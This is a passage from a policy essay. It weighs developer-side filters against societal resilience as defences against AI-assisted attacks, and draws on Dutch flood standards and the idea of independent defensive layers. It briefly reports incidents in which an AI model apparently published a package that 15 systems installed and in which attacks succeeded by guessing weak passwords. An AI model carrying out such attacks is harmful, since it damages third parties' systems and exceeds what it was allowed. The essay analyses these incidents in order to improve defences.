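The last objection is that the effort should not be concentrated on developers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, however careful any one company is. They therefore favour a broad range of defences, of which aligning models is only one, and call societal resilience the most neglected. Their position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares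 AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the view of it as a separate species.

Resilience might mean servers with up-to-date software, suppliers who check orders for dangerous DNA, or vaccines that manufacturers can produce quickly. The Dutch flood standards take resilience into account by allowing floods ten times as often where nine in ten people would leave in time. Similarly, if outside defences stop nine of every ten attacks that an AI model has helped with, the developer's filter can let through ten times as many attacks without increasing the harm, provided that the filter and the outside defences fail independently.

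The package that Mythos 5 published gives a small test of this idea. The library's own security software removed it after about an hour, without Anthropic's help. That shows some resilience, but 15 systems had already installed the package, including one at a security company whose scanner ran it. In the other incidents, simple methods such as guessing weak passwords were enough. The outside defences that existed in 2026 limited the damage but fell well short of nine in ten.

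There is also no agreement on what to build. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that more than 50 experts offered different definitions, from restoring a system after an agent has damaged it to giving regulators proof of good governance. The OpenAI Foundation has nevertheless committed $25 billion to be shared between AI resilience and a second area, health and curing diseases. Until resilience is defined, its capacity cannot be measured, so a developer cannot subtract it from the load.

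Resilience also takes longer to build than a filter. A company can tighten a classifier in a day, while millions of organisations may need years to replace old software, and the margin calculated for a new model lasted only six months. But a patched server resists attackers who use any model or none, including those a company's filter cannot stop because they don't use its model. Resilience is therefore worth funding now, even where it does not yet justify a weaker filter. A developer who wants to count on an outside defence should name it and test it like any other layer, for example by arranging an unannounced trial order with DNA suppliers and counting how many stop it.
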